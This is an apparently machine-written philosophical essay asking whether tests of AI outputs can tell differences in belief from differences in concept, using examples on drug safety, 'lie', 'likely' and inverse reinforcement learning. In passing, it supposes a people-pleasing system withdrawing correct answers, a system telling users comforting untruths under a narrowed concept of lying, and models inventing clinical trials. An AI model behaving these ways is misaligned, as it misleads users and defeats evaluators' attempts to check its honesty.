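# Can behavioural evaluations distinguish differences in belief from differences in concept in AI systems?

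## What is the difference between disagreeing about the facts and using a different concept?

Two people who give different answers to the same question may disagree about the facts, or they may agree on every relevant fact but apply a word to different things. Philosophers call a dispute verbal when it arises entirely from a difference over what a word means. Either explanation is possible when an AI system's answer differs from a person's or another system's. Many tests of AI systems are behavioural evaluations, which use only the system's outputs, such as answers, choices, ratings and generated examples. Whether these tests can distinguish a difference in belief from a difference in concept depends first on what those differences are.

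In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers contrasts a disagreement about a word with a disagreement about facts. The first comes from Herman Melville's novel *Moby-Dick*, whose narrator, Ishmael, declares that the whale is a fish. Ishmael knows that the naturalist Linnaeus disagrees, and he lists lungs and warm blood as what sets whales apart from other fish. The two can therefore agree that whales resemble fish on the surface and mammals in their biology. They disagree only about which of these kinds the word "fish" should name. The second is a dispute over whether O.J. Simpson, the American football player whom a jury acquitted of killing his ex-wife, is a murderer. Both parties mean the same thing by "murderer", but they disagree about what happened, such as whether Simpson attacked her with a knife, so consulting a definition would not settle the dispute.

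### Belief, concept, conception and extension

To believe something is to take it to be true, to some degree. Philosophers call this degree a credence. In an example from *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025), someone with a credence of 0.25 that it will rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four.

A concept is what a person or system uses to decide which cases a word applies to. Philosophers dispute what kind of thing a concept is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005, revised 2019) gives the main candidates as mental representations, abilities and abstract objects. The abilities view is the most convenient for anyone working from behaviour. On that view, having the concept of a cat might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. On one standard account, concepts are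 parts of beliefs. Believing that the Golden Gate Bridge is large, for example, requires some concept of the bridge and some concept of being large. This is one reason why a single answer reflects both a system's beliefs and its concepts.

A conception is the set of beliefs someone holds about the things a concept covers. A vet and a six-year-old may share the concept of a dog, in that they pick out the same animals, although the vet's conception of dogs includes much that the child's does not.

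The extension of a word or concept is the set of things it applies to. Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), warns that this definition is an idealisation, because every object is either in a set or out of it, while "tree" has many borderline cases and no sharp boundary. When a word depends on a scale, two speakers may differ only in their cut-off, the point at which the word starts to apply. This is about the simplest kind of difference in concept. Chalmers imagines one speaker who calls Michael Jordan tall, meaning tall for an academic, and another who denies it, meaning tall for a basketball player. They could still agree on his height to the centimetre.

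Which cases a person or an AI system puts under a word depends on both their concept and their beliefs about each case, and a change in either can move a case on or off the list. In the Simpson dispute, one party counts Simpson among the murderers and the other does not, even though they share the same concept, because they disagree about the facts. So if a system sorts a thousand cases and its list differs from one made by people, the difference does not by itself show that the system has a different concept.

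Matching lists do not prove a shared concept either. Putnam supposes that every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" then apply to exactly the same creatures, but they express different concepts. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites an image classifier that learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. If wolves always appeared in snow and other animals never did, such a classifier would label the photographs as accurately as a zoologist.

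### Sharing a concept that one only half understands

Tyler Burge (1979) argued in *Individualism and the mental* that a speaker's concepts do not depend on the speaker alone, although the cases so far treat them as if they did. He imagined a patient with many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom. The patient also believes that it has now spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. It is natural to conclude that he shared the doctor's concept all along and held a false belief about what it covers.

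Burge then keeps the patient's body, his history and every word he has spoken up to the visit the same, but places him in a community whose doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments. In that community the word does not mean arthritis, and Burge concludes that the patient probably has no beliefs about arthritis at all. The two patients have behaved identically but have different concepts because their communities use the word differently.

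Putnam makes a similar point with trees. He cannot tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still applies only to elms because he relies on other speakers who can tell them apart. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. Putnam uses "concept" for what is in the speaker's head, admits that his concepts of an elm and a beech are the same, and infers that such a concept cannot fix the word's meaning. Burge instead holds that the contents of the patient's thoughts themselves differ. If a concept is whatever a speaker uses to sort cases, the two positions are close, because someone who would take a doubtful tree to a botanist is indirectly sorting with the botanist's test.

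An evaluation that records only the patient's first answer will show him using a wider rule than his doctor. Testers would also have to let him hear the correction to see that he drops this rule at once. The same experiment is harder to interpret with an AI system, because a system trained to please its users might also withdraw a good answer.

Chalmers adds a case in which a dispute is verbal even though both sides defer to their community about what a word means. In an anecdote from William James, people argue over whether a man circling a tree "goes round" a squirrel that keeps the trunk between them. Suppose both sides mean by "go round" whatever their community means by it. They then share a meaning, and one side is wrong about what it is. The argument is still pointless, and finding out the community's meaning would end it. Chalmers therefore counts a dispute as verbal whenever it comes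 wholly from disagreement about what a word means, whether or not the parties, strictly speaking, have different concepts. In practice, a definition is the remedy both for a false belief about a word's meaning and for a difference in concept.

False beliefs about a shared concept can be more fundamental than the patient's. John Dalton, one of the founders of modern atomic theory, believed that atoms are indivisible, while an educated person today believes that they are not. Verdejo, in *Understanding and disagreement in belief ascription*, points out that people ordinarily say that Dalton was wrong and that the two disagree. This is right only if they are talking about the same thing. If being indivisible were part of what Dalton meant by "atom", a modern physicist who splits what we call an atom would not have refuted him, only changed the topic. Verdejo concludes that Dalton had our concept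 but a different understanding, or conception, of it.

Many philosophers and psychologists would say the difference is in the concept itself. According to the "theory theory", a concept gets its content from its place in a body of beliefs, much as a technical term gets its content from a scientific theory. The way people classify things gives this view some support. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surgeons alter a dog to look like a raccoon, and most people, including children, say it is still a dog. They seem to be relying on beliefs about what makes something a dog. If beliefs determine how people classify things, the central ones have a good claim to be part of the concept. Dalton's belief that atoms were indivisible was among the most central he could have held about them. Rane and colleagues lean towards the same view when they write that an Aristotelian and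 a Newtonian physicist could not have had a productive conversation about "motion", because the word belonged to such different theories.

This view makes concepts hard to share. People's beliefs differ everywhere, and if those differences carry over into their concepts, it is unclear how two people could ever have the same concept, or how one person could keep the same concept from year to year. Verdejo also objects that anyone who gives Dalton and the modern reader different concepts still has to explain how they manage to disagree. Pointing out that their beliefs are about the same objects does not explain this. Someone who has not learned that Hesperus and Phosphorus are one planet can believe both that Hesperus is Hesperus and that Hesperus is not Phosphorus. She is not disagreeing with herself, even though her beliefs contradict each other if we consider only the objects they are about.

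Which beliefs count as part of a concept remains an open question. In many cases this hardly matters, since few people would treat an opinion on Simpson's guilt as part of the concept of a murderer, but it does matter for beliefs like Dalton's. For those, a tester has to say in advance which beliefs count as part of the concept. Otherwise, two laboratories could get identical answers and report opposite findings.

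### Five explanations of a differing answer

In an example from Chalmers, Sue has said something false that she did not believe to be false. One person says that she did not lie, and another says that she did. If an AI system says that she lied, there are at least five possible explanations for its answer.

The system may have a different belief, in which case it means the same thing by "lie" as the person does but thinks Sue knew her statement was false. Or it may have a different concept, in which case it accepts that Sue was sincere but applies "lie" to every false statement.

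The system and the person may differ in both concept and belief. For example, the system might call a statement a lie if the speaker had good reason to doubt it, and might also believe, unlike the person, that Sue had good reason to doubt hers. Chalmers calls disputes with this mixed origin partly verbal.

A fourth possibility is that the system has no stable concept of lying. It says that Sue lied and, a few questions later, that another sincere mistake was not a lie, although no difference between the two cases explains the change. Its use of the word is then incoherent, meaning that no single rule fits it. The last possibility, which is common enough to need ruling out, is that the system misread the question, for example as asking whether what Sue said was false. Its answer is then little evidence of its view of Sue or its concept of lying, and clearer wording should remove the difference.

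Agreement can also hide a difference in concept. Chalmers notes that two parties can accept a sentence because they mean different things by it. For example, a system that calls every falsehood a lie will agree with people that every deliberate falsehood is a lie. The difference will appear only when someone asks about an honest mistake.

Whether a system has a false belief or a different concept determines how to correct it. Evidence can correct a belief. If the system wrongly believes Sue was insincere, a message in which she explains why she trusted her source should change its answer. The message won't change the answer of a system that already accepts her sincerity but uses "lie" for any falsehood. That system needs a definition, or retraining on examples where its rule and the human rule give different answers. Similarly, more facts about wolves would not help the snow classifier, but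 photographs of wolves on grass might. Rane and colleagues describe a similar case in young children, who watch the same amount of liquid go into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, then say that the taller glass holds more. The paper concludes that the children lack the concept of volume. They had already seen the evidence that ought to correct an ordinary mistake, which supports this explanation without proving it.

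A difference over words can matter in practice. Chalmers observes that what counts as "murder" or "marriage" can be very important in law, and the same is true of the words in an instruction to a machine. If a system is instructed never to lie, but its concept of a lie covers only harmful falsehoods, it can tell users comforting untruths without breaking the rule as it applies it. Rane and colleagues argue from similar cases that people and AI systems need shared concepts before they can have shared values. Their most serious example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, which they attribute to the car's lack of a concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk.

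### Speaking of belief in AI systems

Whether AI systems have beliefs is controversial. Goldstein and Levinstein examined whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and found the evidence inconclusive. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers proposes a term that lets us compare systems' answers without settling that question. A system has a *quasi-belief* that something is so if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as that of a system that believes it. Philosophers called interpretationists hold that being interpretable in this way is enough for real belief, either on its own or when certain background conditions are met. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) relies partly on that theory to argue that language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act, do have beliefs. Chalmers uses the interpretationists' definition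 without assuming their theory, so saying that a model quasi-believes something leaves open whether it really believes it.

One objection is that the standard for having quasi-beliefs is too easy to meet. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, remarks that by this standard ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, had a quasi-desire to know more about the people who typed to it. He thinks philosophers will eventually have to say which systems have real beliefs and desires. That may well be so, but we can compare systems' answers without settling it. A harder objection to answer is that a model's behaviour may be too unstable to interpret. Chalmers concedes that models lack quasi-beliefs in areas where their answers are inconsistent, but he thinks enough of their behaviour is consistent to support many quasi-beliefs. Friedman and Duede (2026), who are less concerned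 with the metaphysics, also defend relying on behaviour. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, they argue that methods which search a model's internals for states like beliefs are too fragile to justify how much people rely on them.

Suppose we say a model has the quasi-belief that Sue knew her statement was false. This means that the model's answers to a range of questions about Sue fit that interpretation better than one in which it thinks she believed what she said and calls every false statement a lie.

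## Why do answers alone leave the question open?

Suppose a person and an AI model are asked whether a certain drug is safe, and the person says yes while the model says no. The person thinks the drug causes about 1 serious reaction per 1,000 patients, and calls a drug safe if the rate is below 2 per 1,000. Two simple explanations fit the model's answer. On the belief reading, the model uses the same cut-off of 2 but estimates 4 reactions per 1,000. On the concept reading, the model agrees that the rate is about 1 but calls a drug safe only below 0.5. In both cases the model's estimate is above its cut-off, so it says no.

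Many other explanations also fit the answer. If e is the model's estimate and c its cut-off, the model says "safe" when e < c, so a "no" means only that e ≥ c. An estimate of 3 with a cut-off of 1 would also produce a "no", and the model would then differ from the person in both belief and concept.

Asking about more drugs will sometimes settle the matter. If the model overestimates the risk of this drug alone, its answers about the others will match the person's, whereas a model with a stricter cut-off will classify every drug with a rate between 0.5 and 2 as unsafe. But suppose the person's estimates are right and the model overestimates every drug's risk by a factor of four. It will then classify a drug with a true rate of r as safe when 4r < 2, that is, when r < 0.5. A model with accurate estimates and a cut-off of 0.5 would give the same answer about every drug, so no number of such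 answers could favour one explanation over the other. This is called underdetermination. More yes-or-no questions help only if the model's errors vary from drug to drug.

A tester could also ask the model for its estimate, but the answer would again depend on how the model uses the word "serious", which it might apply to some reactions that the person would ignore.

### Translating from scratch

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine considered an extreme case of this problem in *Word and Object* (1960). In what he called radical translation, a translator meets a speaker of an unknown language and has only the speaker's behaviour and surroundings as evidence. A rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit" and tests the guess by trying the word on other occasions to see when the speaker assents. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's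 *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, a second translator could translate it as "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" on the same evidence, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. The first translator might point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" seems to favour whole rabbits. Quine answered that the words she takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case the "yes" fits both translations.

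Few people testing a model will worry about undetached rabbit-parts, but another of Quine's cases is closer to the drug example. Suppose that a certain kind of fly stays close to rabbits, and that the local people know this but the translator does not. A speaker who sees the fly may assent to "Gavagai?" before any rabbit is in clear view. The speaker sorts animals just as the translator does and has one extra belief, about flies, but the translator could easily conclude that the word covers more than rabbits.

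Quine concluded, more radically, that there is no fact about which translation is correct. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence underdetermines translation just as it underdetermines any other scientific theory, and that nobody infers from this that there are no facts about tables or trees. Quine replied that translation would remain open even if we knew the whole truth about nature. The difficulty with the drug remains whoever is right, because even if there is a fact about whether the model's estimate is 1 or 4, its "no" would not reveal it.

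Quine's student Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, described a version of the task that he called radical interpretation, in which the interpreter has to work out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together. The interpreter's only evidence about the speaker's mind is which sentences the speaker holds true. This is close to the position of someone running a behavioural evaluation. (David Lewis, as Chalmers notes, also gave his interpreter all the physical facts about the speaker.) Davidson calls holding a sentence true "the vector of two forces", namely what the speaker takes the words to mean and what the speaker believes. An interpreter who knew either one could work out the other, but knowing only that the speaker holds the sentence true isn't enough to work out either, just as the model's "no" isn't enough to work out e or c.

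Davidson's example involves two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl, which differ in where the smaller mast stands. A ketch sails by and a friend admires the "yawl". He may have mistaken one boat for the other, but if his eyesight is good and his view is clear, he more likely uses "yawl" in an unusual way. The listener decides between these explanations by knowing about the friend's eyesight and where he is standing, which the remark alone doesn't reveal.

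The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another of Davidson's examples, in which a speaker often applies "blue" to things that most people call green, such as emeralds. An interpreter can take her to mean green by "blue" and to be right about emeralds, or to mean blue and to believe falsely that emeralds are blue. Davidson thought that no fact could decide between these interpretations, and that either would work if the interpreter used it consistently. He compared the choice to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or centigrade. More generally, he held that no principle or evidence can force us to conclude that a difference "lies in our beliefs rather than in our concepts".

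If that is right, no behavioural evaluation could prove which kind of difference it had found. But evidence that cannot force a choice between two readings can still make one much harder to believe. Someone who sees emeralds as blue ought to match them with the sky when asked to sort coloured cards, while someone who has only swapped the words ought to match them with grass. Davidson could reply that the sorting needs interpreting too, since she may have misunderstood what counts as a match. The interpreter would then have to suppose a second misunderstanding to save the first explanation, and the next test may require a third. Scientists accept most of their conclusions without ruling out every alternative in this way.

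### Charity and humanity

An interpreter with two unknowns to solve for has to assume something about one of them. The usual assumption is the principle of charity. Neil Wilson named it in the late 1950s, when he was asking how to tell whom or what a speaker is referring to by a name. His rule, which *A New Approach to Charity* quotes, was to pick whatever makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. Quine extended the idea to translation and said that when a speaker's statement sounds startlingly false, the cause is probably "hidden differences of language".

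Davidson holds that interpretation requires charity, which means counting the speaker right in most matters. An interpreter cannot learn what a speaker's words mean without assuming a good deal about what he believes, and at the start she has only her own view of the world to go on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into two assumptions. Coherence is the assumption that the speaker reasons logically, and correspondence is the assumption that he believes what the interpreter would believe in his position. The article adds that it is misleading to describe Davidson's interpreter as maximising agreement, because she should attribute a false belief to the speaker whenever what she knows of his history makes that more reasonable.

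In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed a rival rule, the principle of humanity, based on this allowance for error. Under this rule, the interpreter attributes to the speaker the beliefs and desires she thinks she would have in the speaker's circumstances, including mistaken beliefs. Davidson's more careful statements of charity come close to this, but simpler charity, under which the interpreter chooses whatever reading makes the speaker right, gives a different result.

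If a tester is confident that the drug causes 1 serious reaction per 1,000 patients, then under simple charity the tester assumes that the model knows this too. The model's cut-off must then be 1 or lower, and the tester reports a difference in concept. The same thing will happen in most cases, because a charitable interpreter assumes that the speaker believes what the interpreter thinks is true, and attributes any remaining difference to meaning. This follows both Quine's maxim and Davidson's treatment of the yawl, where the listener reinterprets a word to keep the friend's beliefs reasonable.

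The principle of humanity can support the opposite interpretation. Suppose the tester learns that most of what the model read about the drug was case reports, which doctors tend to write when something has gone wrong. Anyone who had read only those would probably overestimate the risk, so the tester should expect that the model has too. But this fact about the model's training is not in its answers, and a tester who uses it has gone beyond a purely behavioural evaluation.

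A little probability theory makes it clear what these principles contribute. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the belief reading against the concept reading, after the model has answered, are

odds before the answer × P("no" if the belief reading is true) / P("no" if the concept reading is true).

The "no" is certain on either reading, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. A tester who thought beforehand that a wrong estimate was three times as likely as an odd cut-off should still think so afterwards. The principles of charity and humanity are ways of choosing the starting odds, so a tester who relies on charity to diagnose a difference in concept has not found that difference in the model's behaviour.

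It is less clear whether charity suits an AI system. Avramides (2025), in *Charity Goes Deep*, defends Davidson's view that the principle is not optional. Even if Davidson is correct, his argument requires only that a speaker be right about most things. A model that agrees with doctors on thousands of medical facts can be wrong about one drug and still be right about most things, so this broad form of charity does not favour the concept reading of a single answer. It counts more against the hypothesis that the model is wrong about every drug by a factor of four, which would involve many false beliefs. But those beliefs could all have a single cause, such as a skewed set of training documents, and a tester who knew this would find them less surprising.

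Language models also make unfamiliar mistakes, which makes correspondence much harder to apply. The interpreter has to put herself in the speaker's place. That is easy with a friend on a quayside, because she knows roughly what he can see and how people misjudge boats at a distance. But if a model describes a clinical trial that never took place, it is far more likely to have made up something plausible than to be using "trial" in an unusual sense that makes the description true. Simple charity would still have us look for that sense. Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, compare this puzzle to the one social scientists face when people in another culture behave in ways that seem strange. They recommend the pragmatic and pluralist methods that social scientists developed in response, partly because these help to show when behaviour really is irrational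 and is better explained in other terms.

Charity works well for some systems, such as the image classifier that attached the label "wolf" to snow. If we take the label to mean snow, nearly all of the classifier's outputs are true, and we can predict how it will label a husky in a snowdrift. This works because the classifier's errors were regular. When a model's errors are frequent and follow no pattern a person would expect, a tester would do better to set the starting odds from a record of how often the model gets this sort of fact wrong.

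### When two systems make the same predictions

Two systems can make identical predictions using different internal variables, so the problem remains even if they have the same beliefs about everything they can observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when someone could still be sure of translating between those variables.

They consider two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. The models agree exactly on the probabilities of two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each model also contains a latent variable, a quantity that its owner does not observe directly but uses to explain what she or he does observe. Alice's latent variable may be quite unlike Bob's. The paper requires only that each of them fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. The name for this condition is mediation. Formally, X₁ and X₂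 are independent given the latent variable Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Another condition, redundancy, holds when either observable alone determines the latent variable, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A latent variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

Temperature is the standard example. Take two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium, and let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of their molecules. Measuring either chunk gives almost exactly the same temperature, which is redundancy. Once you know the temperature, X₁ provides almost no further information about X₂, which is mediation.

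According to the theorem, Alice can guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If hers is natural, redundancy means that X₁ and X₂ each carry all the information in it. By mediation, any information that X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Bob's variable, so his variable contains everything needed to work out hers. For the converse, Wentworth and Lorell note that Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. For Alice's guarantee to hold in this case, her variable must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ as well, which establishes redundancy.

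The guarantee fails without redundancy. If Alice tracks the temperature of the gas and the exact positions of the molecules in the left-hand chunk, her variable still mediates. But if Bob tracks only the temperature, he cannot recover those positions, even though he and Alice make the same predictions about both chunks.

The result also holds approximately. In a worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was in the majority, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The majority is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. Given the second batch, the remaining uncertainty about the first majority averages 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a single fair flip. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias can work out the majority to within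 about 0.12 bits.

This limits how foreign another system's concepts could be, but only under certain conditions. The two parties must agree on the probabilities of the observables and on how to divide them up. They may disagree about other things, but the theorem guarantees nothing about variables that depend on those things. A given pair of observables may also have no natural latent. When one does exist, the parties still have to find out which words refer to it, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge.

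The drug example shows how much the last condition leaves open. Let X₁ and X₂ be the reactions in two very large groups of patients. Either group would give nearly the same estimate of the reaction rate, and the groups are independent once the rate is known, so the rate is approximately a natural latent. On the belief reading, the person and the model predict different numbers of reactions, so the theorem does not apply. On the concept reading, it does apply, and it guarantees that the person's variable for the rate can be translated into the model's terms. But it does not determine the cut-off either of them uses for "safe", so their cut-offs can differ even if they share the variable perfectly.

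### Inferring what someone wants

Behaviour depends on desires as well as beliefs and concepts, which adds another unknown for an observer trying to learn a person's values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies what goes wrong when a machine ignores how the person understands the situation. If someone is standing in a bicycle lane without realising it, a naive observer might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

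The paper works within inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring the goals behind observed behaviour. The observer watches a path ζ, a sequence of states and actions, and tries to infer the reward function R that the person was pursuing. In the standard method,

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R),

and the observer calculates P(ζ | R) on the assumption that the person planned with a correct model, T, of what each action would lead to. Rane and colleagues replace T with the person's own simplified model, T̃, which they call a construal, and infer it along with the reward:

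P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

The paper also gives an upper limit on how much ignoring the construal can change the learner's performance on the real task. The limit is γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × D, where γ is the weight on future rewards, R_max is the size of the largest reward, and D measures how far the person's model of the task departs from the truth. The factor γ / (1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so even a small misunderstanding could greatly reduce performance for a learner that plans far ahead. An upper limit does not show that such losses occur, so the paper also reports simulations that test whether they do.

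The simulations used small mazes in which three-by-three blocks stood in the way of two goals, one pink and one yellow. Some blocks had a notch, a lighter square through which a traveller could pass. The four types of simulated traveller preferred either pink or yellow, and either used the notches or treated every block as solid. Each type crossed three mazes. The traveller who preferred pink but ignored notches could reach pink in only one maze and went to yellow in the other two. The standard method gave high confidence to the wrong answer, that she preferred yellow. The joint method correctly inferred that she preferred pink, and it did about as well as the standard method for travellers who used notches.

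In either of the mazes where she went to yellow, her path is equally consistent with preferring yellow and with preferring pink but not noticing the notch. Her trip to pink in the remaining maze lets us tell these explanations apart, if we assume that neither her tastes nor her understanding changed between mazes.

Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked them which goal each traveller preferred and whether the traveller had realised that notches were passable. For three of the four types, 98 or 99 per cent identified the preferred goal. In the difficult case 70 per cent did, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The joint method's conclusions about the travellers' preferences correlated with people's at 0.97, against 0.76 for the standard method, though each correlation compares only four scenarios. People can take a traveller's misunderstanding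 into account, but these participants did not have to find the right assumptions for themselves. The researchers had told them that each traveller would always choose the preferred colour if it seemed reachable, and that some travellers might overlook the notches. The joint method had similar help, since the researchers had programmed in the one feature that a traveller could misunderstand. They accept that such a hard-coded model would not be enough outside the laboratory.

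The paper calls its subject concept alignment, but most of its examples would count as differences in belief on the definitions used here. In one, a woman walks to a fast-food restaurant because she does not know that she could reach her favourite bakery through an unlocked building. Her concept of a building, or of an unlocked door, may be ordinary. In the maze, a traveller who treats a whole block as solid may believe that the notch is impassable, or she may not distinguish light squares from dark ones at all. She would take the same path in both cases. Joint inference separated what the travellers wanted from how they understood the maze, but the construals in the experiment gave it no way to determine whether a misunderstanding came from a belief or a concept.

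### The same problem between people

A natural objection is that the same reasoning would leave a doctor's "no" open to two readings as well, yet doctors can discuss drugs with each other. Davidson agreed that the problem is general. He wrote that "interpretation is domestic as well as foreign", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. According to the article, understanding a stranger differs from understanding a neighbour only in how much information we have. Quine, though sceptical about meaning, never denied that translation works in practice.

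Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, argues that this problem affects language models but not people. He imagines two communities in worlds so different that they have no concepts in common, but whose languages happen to use the same words in the same statistical patterns. A language model trained on one community's text could not determine which set of concepts the words express, but a member of either community could, having learned the concepts along with the words.

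This may show that a speaker knows what she means, but it does not show how anyone else, including a tester, could know. Nissani gets agreement within each community by assuming that people with the same nature, culture and environment learn the same concepts. That is sensible for human beings, but like the principles of charity and humanity, it is an assumption about the speaker, and it could be wrong about a particular word. Nissani also says that his two communities are merely possible. Worlds with nothing in common would be very unlikely to produce matching libraries.

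People have advantages that a model may lack. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they had ruled out nearly all the possible meanings before hearing the word. Children who all rule out the same meanings will mostly end up with the same concepts. They also cite evidence that neural networks contain many structures that people can interpret, and that different networks tend to develop similar ones. This is some reason to expect that a model's concepts will often be close to ours, but it is weaker evidence about exactly what a model counts as "safe". A doctor who hears a colleague call a drug unsafe knows roughly what the colleague has read and how much risk the profession tolerates, so the doctor can usually guess whether a disagreement comes from different information or a different threshold for risk. Someone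 testing a new model has to find out both what information it has learned and how much risk it allows before it calls something unsafe.

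## Does removing the disputed word show which difference it is?

A doctor and a model that disagree about whether a drug is safe can look for the cause by discussing the drug without the word "safe". In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers formalizes this approach as the method of elimination. The parties stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about. This new disagreement must be part of the original one and must not itself be verbal. If they find such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, and if they don't, it probably was.

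The new disagreement must be part of the old one, which rules out irrelevant disputes. The doctor and the model may also disagree about the drug's price, but settling that would not settle whether the drug is safe. Under Chalmers's working test, the new dispute is part of the old one if agreeing that the new sentence is true would lead reasonable people to accept the original claim, and agreeing that it is false would lead them to reject it.

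Chalmers applies the method to the argument over whether Pluto is a planet. Once the two sides stop using "planet", it is hard to find anything about Pluto itself that they disagree about. They might still disagree about whether astronomers should use words in whatever way is most useful to science. Settling that could end the argument, but only by settling what "planet" should mean, so Chalmers excludes this disagreement. The same exclusion matters when testing a model. Suppose a tester tells a model that regulators call a drug safe if it causes fewer than 2 serious reactions per 1,000 patients, and the model changes its answer. The model has learned only what regulators mean by "safe", so the change doesn't show that it was wrong about the drug.

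Chalmers recommends a version of the method called the subscript gambit for disputes over "What is X?" questions. Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They stop using "freedom" and call the first ability freedom₁ and the second freedom₂. If they still disagree about, for example, whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, their dispute was real and they can now state it more clearly. If they agree about what each ability makes possible and how valuable it is, they were only arguing about which one to call "freedom".

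If two parties still disagree without the disputed word, their dispute may also be partly verbal. Removing the word can reveal the factual disagreement without showing how much their meanings differ, so a tester has to check for both.

### Three questions for a model

In the drug example, the person estimates 1 serious reaction per 1,000 patients and calls a drug safe below 2. The model says that the drug is not safe. A tester can then ask it three more questions, each in a new conversation so that one answer does not influence the next:

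- How many serious reactions does this drug cause per 1,000 patients?
- Suppose a drug causes exactly 1 serious reaction per 1,000 patients. Is it safe?
- Suppose "safe" means causing fewer than 2 serious reactions per 1,000 patients. Is this drug safe?

The first question is an elimination, because the tester asks for the facts without using the disputed word. In the second, the tester supplies the facts, so the answer depends on the model's cut-off for applying the word, while in the third the tester supplies the meaning, so the answer depends on the model's estimate of the facts. The tester can therefore hold either belief or meaning fixed while asking about the other, whereas Davidson's interpreter had to work out both together.

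| | Person | Model differs in belief | Model differs in concept | Model differs in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the rate | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Cut-off for "safe" | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Original question | Safe | Not safe | Not safe | Not safe |
| Asked for the rate | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Told that the rate is exactly 1 | Safe | Safe | Not safe | Not safe |
| Told that "safe" means below 2 | Safe | Not safe | Safe | Not safe |

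The three models give the same answer to the original question, but each gives a different set of answers to the new questions. The new questions also distinguish a model that overestimates every risk by a factor of four from one that has a cut-off of 0.5, which no number of yes-or-no questions about real drugs could do.

In the last column, correcting either difference alone would leave the model saying "not safe". Chalmers's working test goes wrong in this case. If the person and the model agreed that the rate was 1, they would still disagree about safety, so a tester might conclude that the rate was not part of the dispute. Chalmers warns that such tests have exceptions.

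A mixed case looks like incoherence. A model with an estimate of 1.8 and a cut-off of 1.5 will answer that the drug is not safe, but it will answer "safe" to both the second and third questions, because neither difference is large enough to change the answer alone. The tester could discover this by raising the stipulated rate until the model stops answering "safe", which would show its cut-off, and by varying the cut-off in the definition until the answer changes, which would show its estimate. The second procedure also checks the number the model gives when asked directly, which may be a poor measure of what it believes.

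Real models do not answer perfectly consistently, so the results are evidence rather than proof. Suppose that nine times out of ten, a model gives the answer its cut-off requires. A reply of "not safe" to the second question is then nine times as likely with the stricter cut-off as with the person's. A tester who began by thinking a difference in belief three times as likely as a difference in concept should now think a difference in concept three times as likely. The model's original "no" could not change those odds, because it was equally likely under either difference.

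### What does "likely" mean to a model?

Probability words suit this method because percentages are an obvious replacement for them. Suppose a model says that rain is likely tomorrow and a person says it isn't. The model may think the chance is 80 per cent while the person thinks it is 40. Or both may think it is 60, but the model uses "likely" for chances of 55 per cent or more and the person only for 70 or more. Asking each for a percentage would distinguish these cases.

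*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the probabilities that GPT-4 and 123 people attached to 17 expressions such as "likely". The model and the people gave significantly different numbers for 12 of them. Their medians were 15 points apart for "likely" and 10 points apart for "probable" and "unlikely", but identical for "almost certain". *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80 per cent chance when a human reader takes it to mean about 65 per cent.

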